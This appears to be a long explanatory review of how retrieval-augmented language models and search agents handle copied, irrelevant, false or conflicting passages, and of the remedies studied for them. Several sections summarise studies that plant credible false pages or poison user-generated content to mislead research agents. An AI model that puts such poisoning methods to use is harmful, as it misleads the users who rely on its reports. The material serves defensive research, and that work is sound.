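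A model can seldom determine for certain which blog copied which. Suppose the second and third blogs each have a 50% chance of having copied the first. A blog that copied always agrees with the first, while an independent one agrees 70% of the time if the first is right and 30% if it is wrong. The probability that all three agree is then 0.7 × 0.85² if their answer is right and 0.3 × 0.65² if it is wrong. The ratio of these is about 4, compared with about 13 if the blogs were known to be independent, so even a moderate chance of copying removes most of the weight of their agreement.

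Pages that share unusual wording, repeat the same small mistake or cite the same press release probably have a common source.

### An invented Google update

Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), a first-person account by a specialist in search rankings, describes how copied pages can mislead AI search tools. In 2025 the author asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the latest news in her field. It described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" from Google that did not exist. Perplexity cited two marketing agency blogs, both with invented details that the author took to be AI-generated.

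The story spread across multiple websites. ChatGPT and Google's own AI search features later described the update as real and explained how it had supposedly changed search rankings, though when the author pressed further, the model seemed to identify the update as fictitious. She thinks one AI-written article invented the update and automated sites rewrote it, which gave it several citations. If so, the extra pages should have added almost no evidence, and an AI tool that treats them as independent sources makes the 12.7 error.

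Repetition isn't always necessary, however. In January 2026 the author published an article on her own blog about another fictitious update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, presented the story as fact, including the pizza detail, even though her site was the only source. ChatGPT repeated the story too, but noted that it didn't match Google's formal communications.

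Google would normally announce a real update itself, so the lack of an announcement is a reason to doubt the blogs, even though no page contradicts them. Counting pages misses this evidence. The account doesn't measure how often such errors occur. Google told the BBC, which ran a similar test, that results can be poor when little has been published on a subject.

### What do models actually use?

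Schuster and colleagues measured how much a claim's named source affects which answer a model chooses. They used fictional people, buildings, companies and events from the NeoQA dataset so that the models couldn't answer from memory. They altered single facts, such as a person's nationality, and gave 13 open models two tables that differed only in the altered fact. They then compared the probability of each answer with and without a source attached to the tables. If attributing answer A to a government agency and answer B to a social media user raises the probability of A from 50% to 62%, the model's preference for the agency is 12 percentage points.

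Models use at least the outward signs of a source's authority. All 13 models preferred a claim with a named source to one without. Eleven ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

The models were bad at accounting for the independence of sources. The study paired a claim from a government agency with a contrary claim from social media, and strengthened the social media side in three ways. The table shows the average change in the models' preference.

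| Support for the social media claim | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two copies of the table, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media claim. In the third, they kept the government's claim. A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, yet it had almost as much effect as a second user with a separate table. Naming a second user, who could be an independent witness, had little effect unless the text appeared twice. The models responded mainly to repeated text, which a search also produces when it returns several copies of one article.

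Instructing models to assess source credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Asking a model which sources it trusts is also an unreliable way to predict its behaviour. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's actual behaviour but significantly stronger, and in 38 it was significantly in the opposite direction.

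The models also rarely declined to choose. When two equally plausible tables had no source and "Can't be answered" was one of the options, seven of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 5%, and only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half. Adding sources made little difference for most models.

These were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and they had to choose an option without writing out any reasoning. A stronger model that can reason about where its pages came from might discount the copies. Schuster and colleagues also used exact duplicates, which software could remove before the model sees them. The blogs in the invented-update case are harder to filter because the same false story was worded differently in each.

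## Are agents that search and use tools more fragile?

In most of the tests so far, the model received passages chosen for it. An agent searches for its own passages, reads the results, decides what to look for next, and may then act on what it finds.

Suppose the laptop customer asks the shop's agent to arrange her return. The agent opens her order, sees "collected in store" and concludes that she bought the laptop in a shop. It searches for the rule on shop purchases, finds a page that gives 14 days, and refuses the return on day 20. She actually ordered on the website and only picked the laptop up in the shop, so she has 30 days. Everything the agent read was accurate, but it drew a wrong inference from the order and therefore searched for the wrong rule. A single search on her original question might have returned both rules.

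But unlike a system that searches only once, the agent can open the order again before refusing and notice that it is a web order. Whether agents are more fragile depends on how often they make such mistakes and how often they correct them.

### Thirty steps at 98%

A common argument for fragility multiplies success rates, as in the earlier example of 20 replies in a row. If each of a task's 30 steps succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that all of them do is

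$$0.98^{30}\approx 0.55$$

The 55% figure is exact if 98% is each step's success rate given that every earlier step succeeded. Testers more often measure a step's average success rate over all tasks, so the result depends on how failures are spread across tasks. If they all fall in the same 2% of tasks, perhaps because the search index doesn't cover one product, the agent completes the other 98%. If no two failures fall in the same task, 30 × 2% = 60% of tasks contain one, and the agent completes 40%. With average rates, the 55% figure assumes that steps fail independently. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying component reliabilities in multi-agent systems without evidence that failures are independent.

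The calculation also treats every error as final. Suppose the agent checks each step, catches half of its errors and repeats those steps with the same 98% success rate. Each step then succeeds 98.98% of the time, and the whole task about 74% of the time. If the check catches 90% of errors, the task succeeds about 93% of the time. These figures ignore correct steps that the check wrongly rejects. A modest ability to repair errors can therefore matter more than the number of steps, if the second attempt doesn't fail for the same reason as the first.

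A system can fail even when no single component seems to have failed. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents it as current, and the technician accepts it and takes the wrong action.

### Broken tools and reworded instructions

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data or made tools fail.

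The overall reliability score improved only slightly in about two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily. The consistency score depends partly on whether an agent takes the same route and uses the same resources each time, so an agent can lose points for differences its user wouldn't mind. But outcome consistency, which depends only on success or failure, was also low for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can find more ways to attempt a task.

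Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so random sampling explains little of this variation for those models. On GAIA, the agents browsed the live web, so some of the variation there may come from pages that changed between runs.

Rewording the instructions clearly reduced accuracy in some cases. GPT-4o rewrote each task the way a hurried person might type it, for example "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". Most of the leading models handled the rewording well on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks allow only a few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can send the agent on a different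 series of searches, and each later step builds on the first.

Resistance to tool faults, by contrast, was near its ceiling for most models. The software made each tool call fail with a probability of 0.2, usually by timing out or returning an error. The test is milder than this suggests, because in the code printed in the paper, the software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent receives a result. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the share of calls that end in a lasting fault is

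$$0.2\times 0.7\times 0.5\times 0.3=0.021$$

About 2% of tool calls have a fault, so an agent that makes ten calls has about a one-in-five chance of encountering at least one. Most of these faults are obvious, since a timeout clearly shows that something is missing. Truncated, malformed and empty results are harder to notice, but they make up a tenth of the faults and so affect about 0.2% of calls.

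The format changes also left the facts unchanged. For example, a departure time of 14:00 became 2:00 PM, and the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber". Neither test includes false pages or pages that contradict each other, so the near-ceiling scores don't show how well agents handle them.

Rabanser and colleagues found no decline in agents' resistance to faults and format changes as GAIA tasks got harder, although the easiest tasks take one or two steps and the hardest take six or more. This is only weak evidence against errors accumulating with each extra step, because there were so few lasting faults.

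### Agents with irrelevant text

Lee and colleagues used NoisyBench to compare reasoning models alone with the same models in a workflow that included tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The agents did better than the models alone on clean prompts, but worse when the prompt contained random documents, random conversations or hard negatives.

The paper proposes several causes. An agent's workflow may encourage it to treat whatever is in its context as reliable evidence. A mistaken hypothesis based on a distractor can reappear in later planning steps. Irrelevant text can also lead the agent to call the wrong tool, or to search again and collect more irrelevant text. These causes are plausible, but the comparison can't separate them because it switches the whole workflow on or off. The distractors also came with the question, so the result applies better to an agent that starts from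 a cluttered prompt, such as a long conversation, than to one that has to choose among pages it finds itself.

A more direct test of noisy searches comes from Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TRIO*. They took the top five passages from each search and replaced one or three of them with passages ranked around 1,000th. The questions, from the datasets MuSiQue and Bamboogle, require combining several facts. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the answer key for four of the systems:

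- Search-R1 is a model trained to search while it reasons.
- IRCoT alternates between reasoning and searching.
- DRAG has copies of a model debate whether the evidence is sufficient.
- TRIO-8B, the paper's own system, uses separately trained models to write queries, judge the evidence and answer.

| System | MuSiQue: none replaced | MuSiQue: one | MuSiQue: three | Bamboogle: none replaced | Bamboogle: one | Bamboogle: three |
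|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 46.4 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| IRCoT | 6.9 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 20.8 | 15.2 | 19.2 |
| DRAG | 11.7 | 11.3 | 10.7 | 28.8 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| TRIO-8B | 18.6 | 17.1 | 13.5 | 49.6 | 45.6 | 40.0 |

Search-R1 lost most of its accuracy on MuSiQue when three passages were replaced, and on Bamboogle when one was. Ren and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning doesn't guarantee robustness to irrelevant text.

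The other systems lost much less, so searching in several steps isn't fragile in itself. The test both adds and removes passages. If a removed passage held a needed fact, the context is incomplete as well as noisy.

Search-R1's 1.4% on MuSiQue is even lower than the 5.3% that an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored after a single normal search. Lost evidence may not explain all of that, because exact matching also gives zero to badly formatted replies and runs that end without an answer, and either could have become more common. IRCoT's apparent recovery on Bamboogle, from 15.2% to 19.2%, could easily be chance, since the difference is only five answers out of 125.

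### A false page in front of a research agent

Research agents run a series of searches and write a report based on the results. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests how they react to one false document by adding a plausible page that directly states a wrong answer, while keeping the task, the true records and the search tool the same. It then counts how often an agent gives the planted answer on tasks it had solved without the page. This helps separate the effect of the page from chance, because an agent that had a bad run would be unlikely to arrive at exactly that answer.

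When agents adopted the false answer, their searches were shorter and covered fewer of the records. They took too few steps, whereas the thirty-step calculation suggests trouble from taking too many. A page that states the answer outright gives an agent a reason to stop, while finding the true answer may require comparing several logs or spreadsheets. For the laptop customer, the equivalent would be a blog that gives the period as "21 days" when the correct period is in a schedule attached to the shop's terms.

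*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested two open research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. The researchers wrote credible documents that supported a false conclusion and measured how often the reports endorsed it. That rate depended on how authoritative the source seemed, how it presented the claim, when the document arrived during the research and how the framework was designed. The document's rank in the search results made little difference, and neither did adding more false documents after the first.

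Other models consistently classified the same documents as misleading when asked to check them. This suggests that the information needed to detect the problem was often available, but the agents failed to use it during a long task. However, a model asked to look for errors has an easier job than an agent that finds the document among many others.

A related experiment also found that the first false page causes most of the harm. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulated a social network of AI agents and varied how many of ten search results were fabricated. When a model responded once, without contact with other agents, it accepted the false claim 88.1% of the time with one fabricated result and at least 98.0% of the time with five or more. The 88.1% figure is less worrying if the other nine results didn't mention the claim,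 because the model then had no contrary evidence in its context.

If one page already persuades a model nearly nine times in ten, extra copies can't add much. Repetition can have a larger effect when another source directly contradicts the first page, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier experiments in which repeating a claim strongly influenced models.

### Does searching again repair errors?

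An agent can make up for an incomplete first search by searching again. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the question is how many games a team plays in the league where Barcelona won titles in 1948 and 1949. The first search returned pages about the club's history but nothing about the league's format. The model that checks the evidence classified it as insufficient. The system then searched for "La Liga" and gave the correct answer, 38.

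On average, however, more rounds of searching did little to improve their system's accuracy. With a fixed number of rounds, from one to five, TRIO-8B scored between 15.3% and 15.9% on MuSiQue and between 44.8% and 45.6% on Bamboogle. When the judge could stop the search early, with a limit of three rounds, the scores rose to 18.6% and 49.6%. Apparently, some extra searches replaced a right answer with a wrong one, since three fixed rounds would otherwise have done at least as well as stopping early. The gain on Bamboogle is only five questions, though. Extra searches did little to improve accuracy in the *Minecraft* test either.

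A second search is most useful when it brings new evidence. Suppose a search has a 10% chance of misleading the agent, and the agent accepts an answer only if a reworded search agrees with it. If the two searches are independent and any misleading pages give the same false answer, both will mislead it 1% of the time. But if the second search returns the same page as the first 80% of the time, the figure is

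$$0.1\times(0.8+0.2\times 0.1)=0.082$$

or about 8%, so the check removes less than a fifth of the errors. This is a realistic concern. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that, on many topics, research agents rely on surprisingly few user-written pages even though their queries vary.

The same applies to a second agent that checks the first. Pan and colleagues note that a stage with no new information only reprocesses the shared evidence and may lose details in the handover. They also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

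An agent also needs some reason to suspect that it has made a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. On GAIA, newer models estimated their overall success rate better than older ones, but they were generally no better at telling which tasks they had failed. On τ-bench, newer models were better at this, perhaps because a customer's reactions provide clues that a web page doesn't. Because the agents gave their ratings after the task ended, the results don't show how well an agent notices an error in time to correct it.

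That limit matters most when the agent acts on its conclusion. An agent writing a report can remove a false sentence just before it finishes, but an agent that has issued a refund can't undo it by searching again. On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, although the newest models broke the rules much less often overall.

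## What makes a system more robust?

Engineers can make a system more robust by training the model to cope with bad passages, or by intervening before it reads the retrieved passages, while it writes, or after it has answered. Better search makes bad contexts rarer, while most other remedies change how the model responds to them. A remedy for one kind of imperfect context can make the system handle another kind worse.

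### Filtering, re-ranking and searching again

The simplest remedy is a filter that discards passages with low relevance scores. It takes little compute, but it will sometimes discard a passage needed to answer the question. Suppose a filter wrongly drops 10% of useful passages. If a question depends on one passage, the filter will keep it 90% of the time. If a question depends on three and the errors are independent, the filter will keep all of them only 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time.

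A relevance filter also lets outdated pages through, so the shop has to record which version of its policy is in force.

A reranker can move useful passages up the list, but it requires running another model on the question with each passage. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Robustness Live?*, tested a reranker on seven question-answering datasets. They also tested RankCoT, which replaces the passages with a summary that another model writes after reasoning about them. The table gives average accuracy for an ordinary Llama 3 8B and for three models with extra training on imperfect passages, including the paper's own, NeuRIT.

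| Model | Passages as retrieved | With the reranker | With RankCoT summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.1% | 59.7% | 60.6% |
| InstructRAG | 60.1% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| PA-RAG | 64.2% | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| NeuRIT | 66.3% | 69.5% | 64.0% |

The reranker added three to four points for the specially trained models but nothing for the ordinary model. The summaries helped PA-RAG and hurt NeuRIT, probably because NeuRIT had learned to extract evidence from raw passages. An engineer therefore can't assume that the gains reported in separate studies will add up when the remedies are combined.

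If the passages look poor, the system can reword the query and search again. Each round requires another search and at least one more model call. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, extra rounds helped only when a judge could decide to stop early. Joren and colleagues suggest that their sufficiency rater could make this decision, but they did not test it.

### Compressing the passages

A compressor is a small model that rewrites the retrieved passages as a short summary for the main model. This saves computation, but the summary may omit the sentence needed to answer the question.

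In the master's thesis *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025), Kim trained a compressor on flawed passages to reduce this loss. The search returned five passages for each training question. When at least two contained the right answer, software sometimes replaced the answer in one of them with a wrong name. GPT-3.5 then wrote a summary using only the passages that still contained the right answer, and the compressor learned to produce that summary from all five.

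The resulting summaries were about 5% to 7% as long as the original passages. Llama 3.1 8B answered more accurately from them than from the full passages on all three datasets. Kim's timings also show faster answers, but they cover only the main model, not the compressor.

Kim's compressor still lost a lot of evidence. On questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, a version based on the T5 model kept the right answer in 64% of the cases where at least one passage contained it. An earlier compressor, RECOMP, kept it in 50%. A method that deletes unimportant words instead of writing a summary kept it in 63%, but its output was more than half as long as the original.

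Training on falsified passages contributed little to these results. When Kim added more noise to the test passages, exact-match accuracy on Natural Questions was 32.7% using the compressor with this training and 32.5% using one without it. The compressor with the training was 2.6 points ahead on PopQA and very slightly behind on TriviaQA. Much of the benefit may instead come from the target summaries, which GPT-3.5 wrote from useful passages alone.

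Compression can also hide a conflict. If a summary gives "30 days" and leaves out the help page that gives 21, the main model can't report the disagreement. This helps if the compressor chose the right page, but outside training it has no reference answer to guide that choice.

In the NoisyBench study, Lee and colleagues tried three other methods, which use a language model to refine the prompt or keep notes across tasks. None clearly improved robustness. The methods removed only some of the noise, sometimes discarded necessary information, and relied on a model that was itself vulnerable to the noise.

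### Giving the documents more weight

A system can also change how the model chooses its words. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding for models that pay too little attention to their documents. At each step, the model scores the possible next tokens twice, once with the documents in the prompt and once without them. The software combines the two sets of scores, or logits:

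$$z=(1+a)\,z_{\text{with}}-a\,z_{\text{without}}$$

It then converts the result into probabilities in the usual way. Setting *a* = 0 gives ordinary generation, and a larger *a* amplifies the difference the documents made. The method raised LLaMA's factuality scores by 14.3% when it summarised documents, and was especially effective at overriding memory that contradicted the context.

It needs no training, but the model has to process every new token twice. The engineer also needs access to the raw scores, which a commercial service may not provide.

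Suppose that only two answers are possible for the laptop customer, and *a* is 1. From memory, the model gives the outdated 21 days a probability of 80% and the correct 30 days 20%. After it reads the current policy page, 30 days rises to 40%, which isn't enough to win. In terms of odds, the formula squares the odds with the document and divides by the odds without it. The odds for 30 days become

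$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2\Big/\;\frac{0.2}{0.8}\approx 1.78$$

This is a probability of 64%, so the model now gives the right answer.

Now suppose the model gives the correct answer, 30 days, a probability of 80% before retrieval, and the search returns the forum post with the false figure of 90 days. With the post in its context, the model gives 90 days a probability of 40%, so ordinary generation would still produce the right answer. Context-aware decoding raises that probability to 64%, as before, and the model gives the wrong answer.

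The method can cause errors even when the documents and memory agree. If memory gives the right answer a 90% probability and accurate but cluttered passages lower this to 70%, the formula lowers it further, to 38%. *CoCoA* (2025) describes such over-correction as a weakness of using a fixed *a*. *CoRect* (2026) adds that subtracting the scores often amplifies noise along with the right answer, so its method also checks whether a candidate token appears in the parts of the context that the model attends to.

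Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, put these methods on a single scale. Let *L* be the logarithm of the odds of one answer against another. Then

$$L(\tau)=(1-\tau)\,L_{\text{without}}+\tau\,L_{\text{with}}$$

At τ = 0 the model uses only its memory, and at τ = 1 it generates normally with the documents. Values between 0 and 1 always give a result between these two, while values above 1 go beyond what the model would conclude from the documents. Context-aware decoding sets τ to 1 + *a*. No fixed setting handles every case, because raising τ can only make the answer worse when the document is false and the memory is right, but a τ below 1 corrects too little when the memory is outdated and strong. A setting above 1 can also distort the length of a reply, because the formula changes the score of the token that ends it.

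Jiang and colleagues therefore adjust τ at every token. Their method compares the highest probability the model gives any token when it has the documents with the highest it gives without them. If the documents make the model more certain, τ is set above 1. Otherwise, it is set below 1. The size of the adjustment depends on how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

In the test, each model first answered three versions of the same question without documents. A fact counted as known if the model got all three right and unknown if it got all three wrong, and the rest were dropped. When the model knew the fact and the passage was false, the new method raised exact-match accuracy from below 6% to between 16% and 33% across four families of models. It did not lower accuracy when the passage was true.

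That still leaves at least two-thirds of the answers wrong. The signal itself is probably the problem, because a fluent false passage can also make a model more certain. The similar correction in ClashEval made GPT-4o ignore more true documents.

### Answering from each passage separately

A system can limit the influence of any single passage instead of adjusting the weight of the documents as a whole. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) presents a method that splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A false passage can then directly affect only its own group's answer.

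In the simplest version, each passage forms its own group and casts one vote. Let *A* be the number of votes for the leading answer and *B* the number for its closest rival. If someone alters *m* passages, the leader loses at most *m* votes and the rival gains at most *m*. The leader therefore still wins if

$$A-m>B+m\iff A-B>2m$$

Suppose the model answers "30 days" from seven of ten passages, answers "21 days" from two and abstains on one. In the worst case, altering two passages narrows the vote to 5 to 4, so "30 days" still wins. Altering three could turn it into a 4 to 5 defeat. The guarantee also requires the model to give the same answers from the unaltered passages, so its output must not vary at random.

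Combining written answers is harder than counting votes because the same answer can be worded in different ways. The paper proposes two methods. One extracts keywords from the separate answers and has the model write a final answer from the most frequent keywords. The other combines the groups' probabilities for each next token and limits how far any group can shift the result.

The guarantee protects the leading answer even if it is false. If seven of the ten passages are copies of the old 21-day page, 21 days wins the vote easily. A vote also discards one of two valid answers when a question is ambiguous.

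Answering from each passage separately and then voting also fails when the answer requires several passages. Suppose one passage names Alice as Bob's mother and another gives New York as the birthplace of all Alice's children. Neither passage alone shows where Bob was born, so the model has to abstain or guess on each one, and the vote combines those abstentions and guesses.

Larger groups help only if the necessary passages land in the same group. Randomly dividing ten passages into five pairs puts any two particular passages together one time in nine, and even then they produce only one vote. Larger groups also weaken the guarantee because they leave fewer votes. With ten votes, the guarantee can cover at most four altered passages, and with five votes it can cover at most two.

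This approach requires one model run per group, plus a step that combines the answers. The benefit can be small when a prompt has several problems at once, as it was for the related debate method on RAMDocs.

### Training on bad passages

Developers can also train a model on a mixture of good and bad contexts, so that it learns to use the good ones and ignore the bad. This requires no extra computation when the model answers, but it doesn't reliably work. In the tests in *Where Does Robustness Live?*, a version of Llama 2 13B trained to give right answers despite noisy passages (RetRobust) averaged 56.1%, while the ordinary version averaged 59.9%.

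Joren and colleagues trained models with "I don't know" as the target answer to some questions. The models gave more right answers in many cases, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Mistral 3 abstained more but gave fewer right answers.

Lee and colleagues tried several kinds of training for NoisyBench. They built a dataset in which a question comes alone, with a helpful hint, with a distractor, or with both. Training models to imitate the target answers usually lowered their scores, which the researchers attribute to the models losing existing abilities.

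Reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own answers by reinforcing those that earn a reward, worked better. But if the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the model gets the same reward for using the evidence as for relying on memory or luck. The Rationale-Aware Reward adds a second reward for finding the useful information. The model has to copy or paraphrase that information in a marked part of its reasoning, and a judge model compares what it wrote with a reference text.

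The next table gives the ordinary mean of the 11 NoisyBench scores with hard negatives in the prompt, calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | No remedy | Prompting | Imitating answers | Reward for right answers | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 35.5 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 33.2 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.3 | 50.9 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

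The additional reward contributed about two to three points. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward. The largest model gained only 2.4 points in total.

The paper's own figures are much larger, partly because it uses the harmonic mean. For the DeepSeek model with hard negatives, it reports a 306% improvement, while the ordinary mean rose by 58%.

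One of the paper's most striking results is miscalculated. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, the paper reports that the harmonic mean rose from 35.7 to 55.5, an improvement of 55.4%. But the 11 scores in that row give a harmonic mean of about 44.6, so the improvement is 25%. The ordinary mean rose from 46.6 to 51.0.

Even the corrected result depends heavily on one reasoning test, BBEH-Mini. With random documents, the model scored 15.9 on this test after training with the ordinary reward and 33.4 after training with both rewards. With random conversations or hard negatives, it scored only about 22 after training with both. Without the gain from 15.9 to 33.4 with random documents, the harmonic mean would have been 39.4, only 1.3 points above the 38.1 for the ordinary reward.

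Some of the gain may reflect better general task performance rather than robustness, since Lee and colleagues report that the training also improved performance on clean prompts. The reward requires a reference text for every training question. It trains a model to find useful text among distractors, but not to reject a plausible page that is false.

### Training selected parts of the network

Ordinary training can change the whole network, including parts that don't handle context. NeuRIT first tries to locate the neurons that do. For each neuron, it multiplies the change in activity that a passage causes by a measure of how strongly that activity affects the probability of the answer. It then identifies three groups: neurons that often score highly with relevant passages, those that often score highly with irrelevant passages, and those common to both.

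Training then has two stages. The first teaches the model to produce nothing when the passages are irrelevant, and updates only the neurons in the irrelevant group. The second teaches it to summarise the useful parts of mixed passages, and updates all three groups as well as the three layers where the neurons associated with noise are most concentrated.

For Llama 3 8B, average accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.3% on the seven datasets, though the training questions came from only one of them. Removing parts of the method shows where the gain comes from. These averages cover five of the datasets:

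| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama 3 8B | 62.1% |
| Full method | 68.5% |
| First stage only | 61.2% |
| Full method with randomly chosen layers | 63.7% |
| Full method without changing the neuron groups in the second stage | 68.2% |

The first stage alone made the model slightly worse than an ordinary one, because the model also learned to suppress useful evidence. Changing the neuron groups in the second stage added only 0.3 points. Finding the neurons was useful mainly because it showed which layers to train.

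The results also don't establish that the model learned to abstain. When the passages lacked the answer, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 20.4% to 25.8%. A model that abstained on all of these questions would score zero, so the increase means that NeuRIT gave more correct answers without support from the passages. This is an improvement if the system may answer from memory, but a fault if it is supposed to use only the documents.

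The method requires access to the model's parameters, and the tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters. Gains on three newer or different models were smaller, between 1.5 and 2.8 points.

### Deciding whether to give the answer

A system can still withhold an answer after the model has produced it. Joren and colleagues decide when to do so by combining the model's own confidence with a label for whether the context is sufficient. Using the label alone would discard the correct answers that models often give when the context is insufficient.

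They fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to past answers. With *p* as the model's stated confidence and *s* as 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, the estimated chance that an answer is right has the form

$$r=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1p+b_2s)}}$$

The system withholds the answer if *r* is below a chosen threshold. For example, with invented weights of −2, 3 and 1, an answer with 70% confidence gets an *r* of 0.75 if the context is sufficient and 0.52 if it isn't. With a threshold of 0.6, the system gives the answer in the first case and withholds it in the second. But an answer with 95% confidence gets 0.70 even if the context is insufficient, so the system can still answer from the model's memory when confidence is high.

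The method raised selective accuracy by 2% to 10% over using confidence alone at the same coverage. The gain was more than 10% for Gemma 27B on HotPotQA at the strictest settings, and more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same dataset at about 70% coverage. On Musique, where Gemma answered only 18.4% of questions correctly, the sufficiency label added nothing because the regression gave it a weight of zero.

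This step is separate from generation, so it can't make the answers themselves worse, and the operator can change the threshold without retraining the model. A shop could set a high threshold for questions about refunds and a lower one for opening hours.

Measuring confidence can take a lot of computation, however. For open models, Joren and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge correctness five times. For commercial models, they reduced the computation by asking for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. The system also needs past questions with known answers to fit the weights.

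A false page can defeat both signals. The old 21-day page is sufficient context, and the model may be very confident after reading it.

### Gains in one condition, losses in another

Most studies test a technique on the problem it was designed to solve. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim et al., 2026) instead compares seven techniques on relevant context, irrelevant context, and context that contradicts the model's memory. It uses 11 models, from the old GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1, and three datasets: CounterFact, which contains simple artificial statements; Natural Questions, which has passages from Wikipedia; and DRUID, which has real claims and evidence from the web.

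| Technique | How it works | Designed to | Set-up cost | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains on relevant, irrelevant, empty and conflicting contexts | Do both | High | Low |
| Prompting | Picks the best of 12 prompts | Do both | Low | Low |
| Multi-agent | Checks relevance and faithfulness in separate steps | Do both | None | High |
| PH3 +context | Suppresses memory heads | Follow the context | High | Low |
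| COIECD | Adjusts token scores when it detects a conflict | Follow the context | Medium | Medium |
| PH3 +memory | Suppresses context heads | Resist irrelevant text | High | Low |
| ACD | Mixes predictions with and without context, according to their uncertainty | Resist irrelevant text | None | Medium |

With relevant or conflicting context, a model scores a point if it gives the answer the context supports. With irrelevant context, it scores a point if it gives the same answer it gave from memory. The test therefore rewards a model for repeating a false document or a wrong answer from memory, so it measures how well the model controls which source it uses more than whether its answers are true.

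No technique did best in every condition. In the 2025 version of *CUB*, which covered nine models, PH3 +context consistently helped with conflicting context but did worse than using no technique when the context was irrelevant. ACD showed the reverse pattern. The multi-agent method clearly helped with irrelevant context but did little for the other two kinds. Prompting was fairly stable, with no large losses. Averaged over all conditions, the gains on Natural Questions and DRUID were close to zero.

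This is the problem that Jiang and colleagues describe with their scale, where no fixed setting suits every kind of context.

Artificial tests can make a method look more effective than it is. On CounterFact's conflicting contexts, prompting, fine-tuning and PH3 +context brought every model to a perfect score, but they achieved nothing similar on the other two datasets. DRUID is also a weak test of irrelevant context, because only about 17 of its 4,302 test cases (0.4%) include it. No context was longer than a paragraph, so the results may not apply to prompts with many retrieved pages.

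The right choice therefore depends on the contexts a system usually gets. For example, a technique that adds 10 points on conflicting contexts and loses 5 on irrelevant ones is worth using only if conflicting contexts are more than half as common as irrelevant ones. A shop whose search mostly returns warranty pages would do better with something like ACD, while one whose policies have changed since the model was trained would benefit more from PH3 +context.

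## Do test results predict how deployed systems behave?

A team that chooses a model or a remedy from published results assumes that the test measured what it was supposed to measure, and that the team's own questions and pages resemble those in the test. Resemblance matters because a different mix of contexts can change which model performs best.

### A clean baseline that wasn't clean

*In RAG We Trust?*, a September 2026 study by Iliano Fasolino, corrects serious mistakes in its own earlier version. Fasolino gave a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, three retrieved passages for each of 37 distinct questions, mostly about well-known facts such as where the Eiffel Tower is. Software altered some of the passages by replacing a name, changing a number or inserting a "not".

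The earlier version specified the share of passages to alter, *p*, and converted it to a number of passages, *m*:

$$m=\max(1,\lfloor 3p\rfloor)$$

When *p* is 0, this formula gives 1. The results published as a clean baseline therefore came from prompts with one altered passage.

The data contained signs of the error. In the supposedly clean condition, the model wrote that the Eiffel Tower was in "Madrid, Germany". It answered correctly in 102 of 147 runs in that condition, compared with 115 when the passages really were unaltered. Fasolino had attributed the gap to random variation and strict grading, but a reviewer thought the changes were too lopsided for that, since 14 answers went from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right. In a new experiment where the clean condition really was unaltered, the totals were 115 and 114.

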